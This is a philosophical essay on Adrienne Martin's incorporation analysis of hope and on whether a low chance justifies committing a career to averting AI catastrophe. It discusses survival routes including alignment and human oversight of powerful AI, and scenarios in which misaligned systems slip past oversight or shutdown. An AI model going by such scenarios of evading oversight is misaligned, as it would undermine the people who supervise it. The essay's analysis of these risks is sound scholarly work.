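# The incorporation analysis of hope and planning for unlikely success

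## What the incorporation analysis says hope is

The incorporation analysis is a philosophical account of what it is to hope for something. It comes from Adrienne Martin's *How We Hope* (2013), a book of moral psychology, the part of philosophy that studies how desires, feelings and reasons lead people to act. Martin's central claim is that a person who hopes for an outcome wants it, thinks it possible, and also treats certain feelings, plans and imaginings about it as justified.

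Philosophers disagreed about the worth of hope long before they tried to define it this closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) recounts that Seneca thought hope and fear both belong to an anxious mind that looks too far ahead. Thomas Aquinas, by contrast, counted hope in God among the theological virtues. Analytic philosophers now ask the narrower questions of what hope consists of and when it is rational. On Martin's view, it is hard to answer either question without the other, because part of hoping is taking oneself to have good enough reason for what one does with the hope.

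Her argument starts from two patients, Alan and Bess, who have terminal cancer and have exhausted the standard treatments. Both enrol in an early-phase trial of an experimental drug, knowing that their chance of any medical benefit is below one per cent. Both badly want a miracle cure and say they hope for one. In Milona and Stockdale's (2018) retelling of the case in *A Perceptual Theory of Hope*, they give different reasons for enrolling. Alan hopes the drug will cure him, but because this is so unlikely, he joined mainly to help future patients. Bess joined mainly because she might be the one the drug helps, and that possibility keeps her going.

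Alan's hope plays little part in the rest of his life either. *Hope and Agency* quotes Martin's remark that he rarely appeals to it to justify his decisions, moods or feelings. Bess hopes strongly for something she values highly and thinks very unlikely, which Martin calls "hoping against hope."

Martin held a postdoctoral fellowship in clinical bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health from 2004 to 2006, according to her CV (Claremont McKenna College, 2023). Milona and Stockdale trace Alan and Bess to trial participants she met there. This matters a little because one of her arguments depends on how such patients talk.

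### The standard account

Most recent work on hope begins from the standard account, on which to hope for an outcome is to desire it and to believe that it is possible but not certain. Martin, in *Hope, fantasy, and commitment*, finds versions of this account in Thomas Hobbes and, in the twentieth century, in R. S. Downie and J. P. Day. Downie, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated the two conditions as each necessary and together sufficient. On his version, the outcome can be improbable, but it can't be certain or merely logically possible. Day's 1969 version requires a wish and some degree of probability, "however small".

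One can state the belief condition in terms of credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that a person assigns to a claim. The standard account requires only that her credence be strictly between 0 and 1, so she can hope with a credence of 0.001 as well as 0.6.

The account gets a good deal right. In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Pettit (2004) gives the example of someone watching a replay of a match he knows his team won. He may enjoy every minute, but he cannot hope that they win, because he is certain that they did. People also do not hope for things they are indifferent to.

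Alan and Bess want the cure equally and give it the same credence. If hope were only this desire and this belief, their hopes should match, but they plainly don't. So hope must involve something else, at least when it is strong.

Ariel Meirav takes a sharper case from *The Shawshank Redemption*. Andy and Red are prisoners who both long for freedom and put the chance of escape at about one in a thousand. Red grants that escape is possible but adds that the chance is only one in a thousand, while Andy grants that the chance is only one in a thousand but adds that escape is possible. They agree on every fact, but only Andy hopes. The case of Alan and Bess shows that the standard account cannot distinguish a weak hope from a strong one, and this case suggests that it cannot distinguish hope from its absence. *Hope and Agency* adds a third patient to the hospital example, Chris, who wants the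 cure as much as the others do and hears the same odds, but despairs. It argues that a very low credence leaves hope formally possible but also counts, implicitly, as a reason against it. An account of hope then has to explain how Bess gets past that reason when Chris does not.

This objection rests on the stipulation that Alan and Bess want the cure equally, which a defender of the standard account can refuse to grant. Perhaps Bess wants to live more than Alan does. That reply looks weak to the extent that its only support is the behaviour it has to explain. Alan is dying too, and it would be odd to conclude that he cares less about surviving merely because he relies less on a one per cent chance. A better reply draws on Michael Milona's later work, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, returns to belief and desire alone but uses a richer notion of desire, one partly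 shaped by the belief that the outcome is possible. This may well preserve the standard account's claim that hope consists of belief and desire. But a desire rich enough to distinguish Bess from Alan would have to include much of what Martin wants to add, so the dispute may be partly about whether to count that addition as part of desire.

### What Bovens and Pettit add

Luc Bovens proposed that the missing ingredient is mental imaging. On his view, a person hopes only if she at least occasionally spends mental energy on what the outcome would be like. Most hopeful people do this, but Martin doubts that it marks the difference in question. According to Milona and Stockdale, she objects that Alan and Bess might picture their recovery in much the same way and still hope differently. Other critics add that a despairing person can picture the outcome too, perhaps in painful detail.

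Pettit thinks the standard account captures a thin core, present wherever people use the word "hope", which he calls superficial hope. He also describes a substantial kind, which he models on precaution. Suppose a householder agrees a price of $100,000 with a builder for a renovation. The usual advice is to make every other decision about the renovation as if the bill will come to about $110,000. She need not believe the higher figure. She sets her belief aside and chooses furnishings and designs on the cautious assumption, and she keeps to it even when she learns that some material has fallen in price.

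Substantial hope works in the same way for a prospect that one wants. Someone who thinks success is unlikely may lose heart and stop trying, which guarantees failure. If she can't influence the outcome, she may lose heart and give up other goals that she could have reached. To guard against this, she acts as if the prospect will come about, or as if it has a good chance. Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve". It also makes her steadier, because her conduct no longer changes with each piece of news.

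Martin objects that this doesn't sound like Bess. If Pettit were right, Bess would say something like "the chance is one in a thousand, but don't think about that." The patients Martin has in mind say "the chance is one in a thousand, but it is possible." They keep the odds in view and tend to "hope for the best, plan for the worst", a phrase Milona and Stockdale quote from Martin. Martin also says that Pettit has described something closer to faith than to hope.

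This is fairly thin psychological evidence, since it comes from one philosopher's acquaintance with patients in trials. It doesn't show that nobody hopes in the way Pettit describes, and people surely do sometimes get through a bad year by refusing to think about the odds. But Martin needs only a weaker claim. If Bess can hope strongly while fully aware that her chance is one per cent, then acting as though it were higher cannot be what makes a hope strong. The two accounts also have different implications for planning, because someone who acts as if success had a good chance has less reason to keep a backup plan than Bess, who never stops believing that the drug will probably fail.

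Some philosophers equate hoping for an outcome with setting oneself to pursue it, and Martin also rejects this view. Bess's case again offers a reason to reject it, since she goes on hoping after she has enrolled and taken the drug, when she can do nothing more to make it work.

### The four elements

Martin keeps both conditions of the standard account and adds two more. In *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, Blöser and Stahl (2017) list these four elements and the norm, if any, that applies to each.

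1. The person is attracted to the outcome. Martin uses "attraction" for the bare state of being drawn to something, before any thought about whether it is worth pursuing. No norm governs it. Bess's wish to live is neither a correct nor an incorrect piece of reasoning, and someone who felt no such pull would not be making a mistake in logic.

2. She believes that the outcome is possible but not certain. The norms here are theoretical, which is to say that her credence should follow the evidence. If everything known about the drug puts the chance of benefit below one per cent and Bess puts it at twenty, she has gone wrong, however much comfort the belief gives her.

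3. She treats that chance as good enough to permit hopeful activities. Martin calls this the licensing stance. It leaves the credence exactly where it was, and it does not turn the chance into a reason for anything. Blöser and Stahl use Martin's term "enabling condition": the chance lets other considerations count as reasons, rather as a driving licence permits someone to drive without giving her anywhere to go. The norm is practical. What matters is whether taking the stance fits with and promotes the person's other aims.

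4. She treats her attraction to the outcome, or the features that make it attractive, as a reason to engage in those activities. The same practical norm applies.

"Hopeful activities" covers the plans, feelings of anticipation and imaginings that a person directs at the outcome. In Martin's account, the plans usually include a backup plan. The imagining is often fantasy in the fairly literal sense of a story about the outcome with oneself in it, and anticipation is the feeling behind thoughts that begin "wouldn't it be wonderful if". Martin tests all of these against what she calls a rational scheme of ends, which is the whole set of a person's aims, ordered so that the person can pursue them in one life. She draws the idea from John Rawls's account of a rational plan of life.

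Under this division of norms, only evidence bears on Bess's credence, so she may not raise it to cheer herself up. But she may spend an hour imagining her recovery because it cheers her up, provided that the hour fits with her other aims. Evidence alone therefore doesn't determine how much of her life to build on that credence. Blöser and Stahl quote a passage in which Martin combines the two norms, saying that a powerful hope is rational as long as the hopeful activity promotes the person's rational ends and does not cause her to adjust her probabilities irrationally.

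Alan treats the slim chance of a cure as permitting a little positive feeling, thought and planning about it, while Bess treats the same chance as permitting a great deal. Martin holds that both may be fully rational, because Bess may need that much to keep her scheme of ends intact and Alan may not. The difference is one of degree, which is an advantage over Pettit's division of hope into two kinds, since Alan also hopes but feels, thinks and plans less on the basis of the chance.

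### Why "incorporation"

The name comes from Immanuel Kant, who claimed in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* that an incentive can determine a person's will only in so far as she has incorporated it into her maxim, the principle on which she acts. On this view, a desire alone cannot make a rational agent act. Suppose a man lies awake, furious at the noise from a neighbour's party. His fury may be entirely involuntary. But if he gets up and goes over to complain, then on Kant's view he has accepted the fury, or the noise behind it, as a reason to go. He could have declined to, and because he accepted it, other people can fairly ask him to defend what he did.

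Martin applies this to hope. Stonestreet, in a review of *How We Hope*, calls the resulting picture of motivation dualist because it gives people two distinct capacities, one for being attracted to outcomes and one for treating those attractions as reasons. Bess is not answerable for wanting to be cured, but she is answerable for what she does with that desire, and someone could ask why she lets it shape her whole outlook when the odds are so poor. Stonestreet imagines her conceding that the chance is remote and replying that using it to stay optimistic is the only way she can hold herself together. Her reply defends the hoping by what it does in her life, without arguing that the drug is more likely to work than the doctors think.

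Martin's earlier paper *Hopes and Dreams* (2010) argues that hope, though elaborate, has no special power to move people. It describes hope's motivational core as simply that of an endorsed desire. On this view, people who credit hope with a unique force are usually noticing the effects of something that accompanies it, such as fantasy.

A common complaint is that the incorporation analysis asks too much reflection of ordinary hopers. A child who hopes for snow looks out of the window without first judging that the chance of snow permits her to. Martin partly allows for this by writing that a hopeful person "stands ready" to offer a justification, which is weaker than having gone through one. Stonestreet takes incorporation to be a reconstruction of what goes on in hoping, which is available to the person when she reflects and does not require conscious deliberation at the start. Even so,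 Gabriel Segal and Mark Textor, whose criticism *Hope and Agency* reports, think that people can act on a hope without even being ready to justify it.

Martin also defends her analysis by limiting its claims. She describes hope "in the fullest sense" and, unlike Downie, does not offer necessary and sufficient conditions. She treats hope as a syndrome, a cluster of feelings and activities that tend to occur together but need not all be present. Something has to connect them, or any stray daydream could count as part of the syndrome. For Martin, incorporation provides the connection, because a daydream belongs to the hope when the person takes her desire as a reason for daydreaming.

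Because the analysis is limited to hope in the fullest sense, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that it is something less. Milona and Stockdale find this reply unconvincing for recalcitrant hope, which persists although the person judges it unjustified. The limit is much less of a problem when the person is deliberating. Someone who asks herself whether a slim chance is worth years of work is already looking for a justification, and Martin's four elements fit this kind of hoper best.

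### Hope, optimism and the question about AI

Everyday speech often treats hope and optimism as the same thing, but they need to be distinguished here. Optimism about an outcome involves confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests analysing it as a desire together with the belief that the outcome is more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. Hope doesn't require such a belief. A person can say without contradiction that she is pessimistic about something and still hopes for it, as Milona and Stockdale point out, though she cannot both hope for it and despair of it. When Stonestreet's Bess talks of staying optimistic, she is talking about her spirits, and her estimate of the chance of success is still below one per cent.

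Someone could also be pessimistic but hopeful about artificial intelligence. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. One reason to do it is to avert AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a permanent and comparably bad loss of control, caused by advanced AI. Two researchers might both badly want catastrophe averted and both think, on the same evidence, that it will probably happen. One wishes the field well but spends her career on something else. The other spends her career on alignment, or founds an organisation and asks other people to spend theirs on it. On the standard account their hopes are the same, just as Alan's and Bess's are.

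The second researcher works to raise the chance of the outcome she hopes for, whereas Bess can do nothing to improve the drug. But the researcher gives up whatever else she could have done with those years, while Bess had no standard treatment left to give up when she enrolled. Someone who founds an institution also commits other people's money and careers. On Martin's analysis, Bess's hope can be rational at odds of less than one in a hundred. Can the analysis also justify organising a career or an institution around averting AI catastrophe when the people involved think they will probably fail?

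## Stating what is hoped for and how likely it is

A person has to know which outcome she is hoping for before she can ask what its probability permits her to do. Alan enrolled in the drug trial mainly to help future patients, and doctors are presumably much more likely to learn something from a trial than any one participant is to be cured by it. If Alan defended enrolling by citing the odds of a cure, his decision would look far worse than it was.

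"Averting AI catastrophe" can refer to at least four outcomes. A person may hope that humanity survives by any route, that one particular route works, that one project contributes to that route's success, or that her own work is decisive. If her work is part of the project and the project is part of the route, each outcome after the first requires the one before it and so cannot be more probable.

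People don't desire these outcomes in the same order. Most who work on the problem presumably want humanity to survive and would be delighted if somebody else managed it. They want the broadest outcome most, but their daily work bears on a much narrower one. This makes it easy to defend the narrow plan by citing the probability of the broad outcome.

### Four routes to survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) distinguish the ways humanity might survive AI by starting from a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways each could be false.

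- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, count against this. Nor would the barrier have to fail completely, since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years, although every country would have an interest in carrying on.
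- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. The authors expect those goals to conflict with human ones, because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that does aim to destroy humanity. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate over a long period.

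Debates about AI risk usually assume that humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, praises the paper for reversing this and asking what would save humanity, because that question divides up the possibilities better. It also helps someone who is trying to state a hope, because she can see that "humanity survives" includes futures in which alignment research failed and futures in which nobody ever needed it.

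The word "survives" also needs a careful definition. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and count three things as failing to survive: extinction, a drastic and very long fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Some futures of that kind might still be bad enough to count as AI catastrophe, so the probability of "doom" in their sense may differ from the probability of AI catastrophe. In their reply to critics, they also acknowledge that their definition of doom leaves out a future in which people live on indefinitely at a very low level of welfare, though hardly anyone who hopes that humanity survives is hoping for that.

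Each route's prospects are open to dispute. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that the paper never establishes that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since states also have conflicting goals and mostly don't obliterate one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that deterrence keeps the peace between states of roughly comparable power, and humans might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful system. They add that they claimed only to give reasons for lowering the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. That is a fair defence, but two careful people could still give the alignment route very different odds.

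### How the chances combine

The paper treats the four routes as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. Let T, C, A and O stand for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. The symbol ¬ marks failure, and the vertical bar means "given that". The probability of destruction, D, is then

$$P(D) = P(\neg T)\times P(\neg C\mid \neg T)\times P(\neg A\mid \neg T,\neg C)\times P(\neg O\mid \neg T,\neg C,\neg A)$$

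If each of the four routes has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the routes a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working. Her estimate of the chance of destruction is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The same figures can be used to calculate the chance that each route is the one that saves humanity.

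| Route | Chance that it works if the earlier routes fail | Chance that the earlier routes all fail | Chance that this route saves humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Alignment | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 36% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | | | 78.4% |

When someone asks the alignment fan about her hopes, she could truthfully say "50%", "36%" or "78.4%". She thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment will work if it is needed, a 36% chance that it will be what saves humanity, and a 78.4% chance that humanity will survive by some means.

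It is easy to attach a correct number to the wrong outcome. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* compares an optimist, who gives every route to survival a 90% chance, with a pessimist, who gives every route 10%. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 65.61%, which is 6,561 times the optimist's 0.01%. The preprint mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, saying that the optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher. Their estimates of that chance are 99.99% and 34.39%, which differ by a factor of less than three.

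The arithmetic behind the paper's more modest conclusion is correct. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the risk of destruction under 5%. Whether 75% is too confident depends on the disputes about each route.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the routes depend on one another more than giving each a 50% chance implies. People will probably oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI, which is useless if alignment has failed. If half of oversight's 50% chance of working comes from such methods, that chance falls to 25% once alignment fails, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. (He calls this an increase of about a third, but it is a half.) If oversight might also rely on a ban, the chance of destruction reaches about 10.4%.

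Grossi accepts the paper's formula, which already uses the probability of oversight given that alignment has failed, but objects to filling it in with 50% out of ignorance. His own figures aren't much firmer, since he divides the chance of oversight equally among whatever methods he lists, and listing three instead of two changes the answer. But his warning about dependence is sound, and it applies to anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several safety measures as though nothing could defeat them all at once.

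The paper's list of routes may also be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, says it somewhat neglects "multipolar" futures, which contain many superhumanly intelligent systems. In some of these, aligned systems might hold the misaligned ones in check. Since a neglected route can only add to the chance of survival, Dung regards this method of listing routes as giving an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe. He would combine it with the traditional method, which starts from the conditions required for catastrophe and, he thinks, gives a lower bound.

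Cappelen and colleagues accept the multipolar route and agree in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will miss a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter probably cover the main reasons. This comparison seems too generous. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, whereas nobody has seen a species survive the arrival of something more capable than itself. Grossi shows how sensitive the figure is to unknown routes. Adding one with a 50% chance cuts the 6.25% to 3.125%, but if that unknown is four separate routes, each with even odds, the figure falls to about 0.4%.

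### One researcher's three credences

Suppose that an alignment researcher who thinks humanity will probably fail puts numbers on her hopes. They are invented, but they are the sort of numbers that a pessimist in the field might give. Her credence is

- 10% that humanity avoids AI catastrophe by any route,
- 2% that humanity avoids it and her research programme helps to bring this about,
- 1 in 10,000 that the outcome turns on her own work, so that humanity avoids catastrophe and would not have done so without her.

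The 10% doesn't commit her to thinking any one route is promising. If she gave the four routes equal chances, each would need only about a 2.6% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed. Part of her 10% may also come from routes nobody has thought of yet, which raise humanity's chance of survival without helping her programme.

Suppose a friend asks why she has committed the next ten years to this programme, and she answers, "Because there's a one in ten chance that we make it." Her answer is true, but it doesn't support her choice. In four fifths of the cases that make up her 10%, humanity survives without any help from the programme, perhaps because progress stalls or because another group's method works. She could cite the same 10% for a rival programme with a 4% chance of helping, or for one with no chance at all, so it can't be her reason for preferring this one. Her choice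 depends instead on the 2% chance that this programme helps, and if she thinks that is enough, she has to explain why a chance that small justifies the commitment.

The 10% is the right figure for other decisions. If she is wondering whether to save for old age, it matters only whether someone averts the catastrophe, not who does. A colleague might make the opposite mistake and tell her that the programme is pointless because there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her own contribution will be decisive. That figure matters when she asks what the world would lose if she left, but it is far too low as a measure of what everyone in the programme might achieve together.

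Even the 2% may overstate how much the programme improves humanity's chances, because the programme could help bring about survival without being necessary for it. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people choosing between safety strategies should perhaps look at the probability of doom given each strategy. The researcher would then compare humanity's chances of survival with and without the programme. If they are 10% with it and 9% without it, because other groups would have done some of the same work, the programme adds one percentage point.

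A programme could also do harm. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody pushes through a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Grossi worries about the reverse case, in which research funding dries up because of an attempted ban, powerful AI arrives anyway, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. The researcher therefore can't simply add up the ways her work might help and call the total its chance of doing good. She also has to allow for the chance of harm, though she has no figure for it from either scenario.

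### What the published estimates support

The researcher's 10% chance of survival implies a 90% chance of catastrophe. The best figures for comparing this with AI researchers' views come from a 2023 survey, published in 2025, whose results Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline.

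Of the 1,321 researchers who answered, half gave 5% or less. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The middle 90% of answers were between 0% and 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. Kauk also cites a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament in which the estimates of specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) differed by roughly a factor of ten.

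In November 2026 Kauk asked the survey's question of 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. (This is a chance of catastrophe, so it is unrelated to the researcher's 10% chance of avoiding one.) Kauk says that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, despite their close agreement. The models probably learned from what people had already published, including expert polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned such things as surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting the models as 241 more experts would therefore largely mean counting the same human opinions again.

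Some critics think nobody should put numbers on this. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no suitable past cases to reason from. In its view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Their review is evidence about the quality of those papers' arguments and doesn't show that the risk is low.

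*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* responds to this sort of worry by arguing that people managing risks often have only contested and imprecise expert judgments, and must use them whenever they can't avoid choosing. That seems right for the researcher. A government might reasonably refuse to restrict other people because of such numbers, but she will spend the next ten years on something whether or not she has a reliable estimate. Still, the critics give her a good reason not to treat her 10% as if she had measured it.

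The evidence norm requires her credence to follow the evidence, and the disagreement is part of the evidence. About nineteen in twenty of the surveyed researchers gave catastrophe a lower probability than her 90%. She may still be right, since they answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation. But she should be able to say what she knows or weighs differently, and if she can't, she should move her estimate towards theirs.

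Her estimate should also be a range. Cappelen and colleagues describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each route to survival between a 5% and a 25% chance, which puts the chance of destruction between about 32% and 81% (the preprint mistakenly gives the lower end as 24%). A moderate range for each route thus produces a much wider range for the overall outcome. An honest researcher might say that her best guess for survival is 10%, that she could be persuaded of anything from 3% to 40%, and that most of the researchers in the survey would put it far higher.

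She may not quote the 90% chance of catastrophe when she asks a donor for money and then fall back on the survey's median, which leaves a 95% chance of survival, when she wants reassurance. Each figure has some support, but if she switches between them according to what she needs, her credence no longer follows the evidence. If her plan makes sense at one end of her range but not at the other, she has to admit that it depends on a question she hasn't settled.

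She can't get the 2% from the survey, since nobody asked those researchers about her programme. If she came to agree with their median and put survival at 95%, the 2% might not rise, because the extra chance of survival could come from a technical plateau or somebody else's work. She has to base the 2% on what the programme has achieved so far, what else would have to go right, and whether anyone would use its results in time.

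## Judging whether a slim chance permits hopeful action

Suppose the researcher puts the chance that humanity survives and her programme helps at 2%. A colleague with the same evidence might agree with that figure but still tell her it is too low to spend ten years on the programme. Their disagreement is about what a 2% chance permits a person to do, which on Martin's analysis means they disagree about whether to take the licensing stance towards that chance.

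### The chance and the reason

A woman leaves her scarf on a train. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the lost property office has it, and she phones to ask. Her reason for phoning is that she wants the scarf back, not that the chance is 5%. A stranger's umbrella from the same carriage may have the same chance of reaching the office, but she has no reason to phone about that. If she had watched the scarf blow into a river, she would want it just as much, but phoning would be pointless. Her desire counts as a reason to phone only because the office might have the scarf.

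Martin has this role in mind when she calls the probability an "enabling condition". Blöser and Stahl explain that the hoper doesn't have to think the probability counts in favour of the activity, only that it doesn't count against it. The licensing stance doesn't move anyone to act. Stonestreet points out that the person still decides whether to adopt her desire as a reason, so the woman could agree that 5% is enough for a phone call and not make one.

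Whether a 5% chance is enough also depends on the activity. It may be plenty for a two-minute call but far too low for taking a day off work to search the depot. She might do both if the scarf matters enough to her, and she will probably buy another before winter either way.

Someone used to weighing risks may object that a chance does more than permit action, since the woman would have a much better case for going to the depot at 50% than at 5%. Expected value, which multiplies what an outcome is worth by its probability, explains the difference. But it is consistent with Martin's main point, because a 50% chance of recovering something worthless to her is still worth nothing. The probability affects how much her desire counts, but it gives her no reason without the desire. Expected value fits daydreaming less well. If she passes a dull journey imagining the scarf back round her neck, she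 isn't trying to get it back, and her pleasure needn't shrink in proportion to the odds. Martin wants one account that covers both the daydream and the phone call.

Rachel Fredericks (2016), reviewing *How We Hope* in *Mind*, gives a political example. She hopes that somebody will get *Citizens United* (the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate spending in elections) overturned. On Martin's view, she may judge that she has adequate reason to feel joy when she imagines this and to spend time working out how to bring it about.

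### When the permission is rational

Under Martin's norm, a hope is irrational if it works against the person's rational ends or distorts her credence, and it can do either without the other. If Bess spent her savings on a house to live in after her recovery and left her children with nothing, she would be acting against her own ends even if her credence stayed below 1%. If she instead spent an hour each evening imagining her recovery, she would harm no one, but after a month she might come to think her chances were even. Her hope would then be irrational, even though the imagining had served her ends well enough.

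It is less clear what has to promote the person's ends. Blöser and Stahl consider three candidates: the outcome itself, the aims of the hopeful activities, and the effects of engaging in those activities. Bess can't make the drug work by hoping, so her hope has to be judged by its effects on the rest of her life. Blöser and Stahl find this too instrumental, because they think some hopes matter as part of who a person is. The researcher can judge her plans by whether they bring the outcome nearer, as they are supposed to. But when she pictures a future in which the problem has gone away, that activity, much like Bess's hope, has to be judged by its effects on the rest of her life.

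Alan and Bess can both satisfy Martin's norm because they have different ends, so neither can accuse the other of a mistake merely for hoping more or less.

Moellendorf (2020), in *Hope and Reasons*, distinguishes attitudes that reasons permit from attitudes that reasons require. Someone who has followed a proof to the end has to accept the theorem. Someone who decides on a career in humanitarian service has done something reasonable, even admirable, but other people don't have to do the same. Moellendorf thinks hope resembles the career choice. A person can go wrong by hoping, but it is much less clear that she goes wrong by not hoping.

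He allows one exception, for a person who needs hope to make her do what she already has most reason to do. Suppose she can choose only one of two actions, and each has an opportunity cost, the value of what she gives up.

| | Benefit | Opportunity cost | Chance of success | Moellendorf's expected value | Expected value if she pays the cost either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 20 | 30% | 24 | 10 |
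| Action B | 20 | 2 | 70% | 12.6 | 12 |

Moellendorf subtracts the cost from the benefit and multiplies the result by the chance of success, so A comes out well ahead. But the agent may shrink from A because it will probably fail. If only hope would get her to choose A, she ought to hope. He calls this requirement remedial because she would not need hope if the reasons for A had motivated her.

His arithmetic could mislead anyone deciding how to spend ten years. He subtracts the researcher's sacrifice before multiplying by the probability of success, which counts the sacrifice only if she succeeds. But she gives up her ten years whether or not the programme works. If the sacrifice counts either way, A is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 and B is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. B is then the better choice, and someone whose hope gave her the courage to choose A would be making a mistake. The correction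 doesn't refute the idea of a remedial requirement, but the example shows how easily a person could think she lacked courage when she had judged the odds correctly.

Moellendorf also considers whether hope's other benefits might make it required. Hope can hold off anxiety, but so can accepting whatever happens, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus recommended. Hope can keep people working together for a just cause, but so can solidarity or a sense of duty. He concludes that hope is required only in the remedial case.

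Bess may be closer to that case than she first appears. If optimism is the *only* way she can cope, acceptance isn't open to her, and she would be working against her own ends by not hoping. But that requirement would come from her own needs and would not apply to Alan. Likewise, if a colleague shares the researcher's credence and her wish to avert catastrophe, she can't call him irrational just because he doesn't share her hope. He might have a moral duty to help, but she would need a separate argument for that.

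### Whether the permission is too easy to get

If a hope is rational whenever it benefits the person who holds it, almost any chance above zero might seem to permit almost anything, since she could apparently defend any hope, however remote, by pointing to some benefit. Martin's own example adds to this worry. She asks whether it could be entirely rational to see the well-known duck-rabbit drawing as a lamp post in return for a million dollars, and answers that this would be weird but potentially rational.

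The norm is stricter than this suggests, because it applies to each activity separately and takes the downsides into account. Consider a man whose lottery ticket has one chance in a hundred million of winning. On the bus to work, he may daydream about spending the jackpot, since this does him no harm and makes the ride more pleasant. But the same chance doesn't justify resigning when he arrives. Martin seems right to be stricter about plans that risk serious losses than about harmless daydreams.

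A harder problem arises when a person has built her other ends around the hope. A treasure hunter might spend thirty years looking for one wreck. His friends are all divers, he earns his living by giving talks about the search, and he would hardly know what to do if it ended. His hope does hold his scheme of ends together, but only because he arranged the scheme to suit the hope. An alignment researcher could end up in a similar position after eight years, with her income and most of her friendships tied to the work.

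Martin can answer that she requires a *rational* scheme of ends, not just an orderly life. That is correct, but it reopens the question of whether a hoper should ever have built his life around so small a chance, and he can't settle that by citing the life he built. The researcher would do better to ask whether a 2% chance is enough before she commits herself, while she can still judge the plan by ends that don't depend on it. If she asks later, she should try to leave out the ends she has only because of the hope.

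### Whether there is a minimum chance

Requiring a minimum probability would make it harder for a slim chance to permit hopeful action. Philosophers have proposed such a minimum for hope itself and, separately, for rational hope.

Few philosophers argue that an outcome must have some minimum probability before a person can hope for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds only one who does among the philosophical accounts it surveys, Wheatley in a 1958 paper. Psychologists have been more willing to set a minimum, and many of their early studies took hope to involve seeing the outcome as having a certain probability. In *Hope and Agency*, Béatrice Han-Pile gives two reasons against a minimum. The first is that nobody could say where to set it, since a percentage that leaves one person hopeful is much too low for another. The second is that any minimum would probably exclude hopes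 like Bess's, which most need explaining.

In a review of *How We Hope* for *Philosophy in Review*, Ben Sherman (2014) suggests that a person may grant that something could happen while treating it as impossible for practical purposes, as he does with the possibility of an empty road at rush hour. If people hope only for what they consider possible in practice, the standard account needs only a small change to distinguish hope from despair. This proposal sets no probability threshold for everyone, but it suggests that Alan, Bess and Chris could agree on the odds while only Chris has stopped regarding a cure as a real possibility.

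Moellendorf argues that a hope can be unwarranted simply because its object is so unlikely. He imagines someone who hopes that Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, will become President of the United States. The US Constitution reserves that office for natural-born citizens, and although Congress and the states could amend it for her, they almost certainly won't. He thinks hope requires a much lower probability than belief does, but still requires a minimum.

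He doesn't give a figure, because he thinks the minimum depends on what a person loses by hoping. Courts similarly demand stronger proof before they imprison someone than before they make him pay damages. The minimum may be very low for a patient who has little to lose by hoping for a cure, but it may be high for a political party whose hope of victory encourages a strategy that could end in a crushing defeat.

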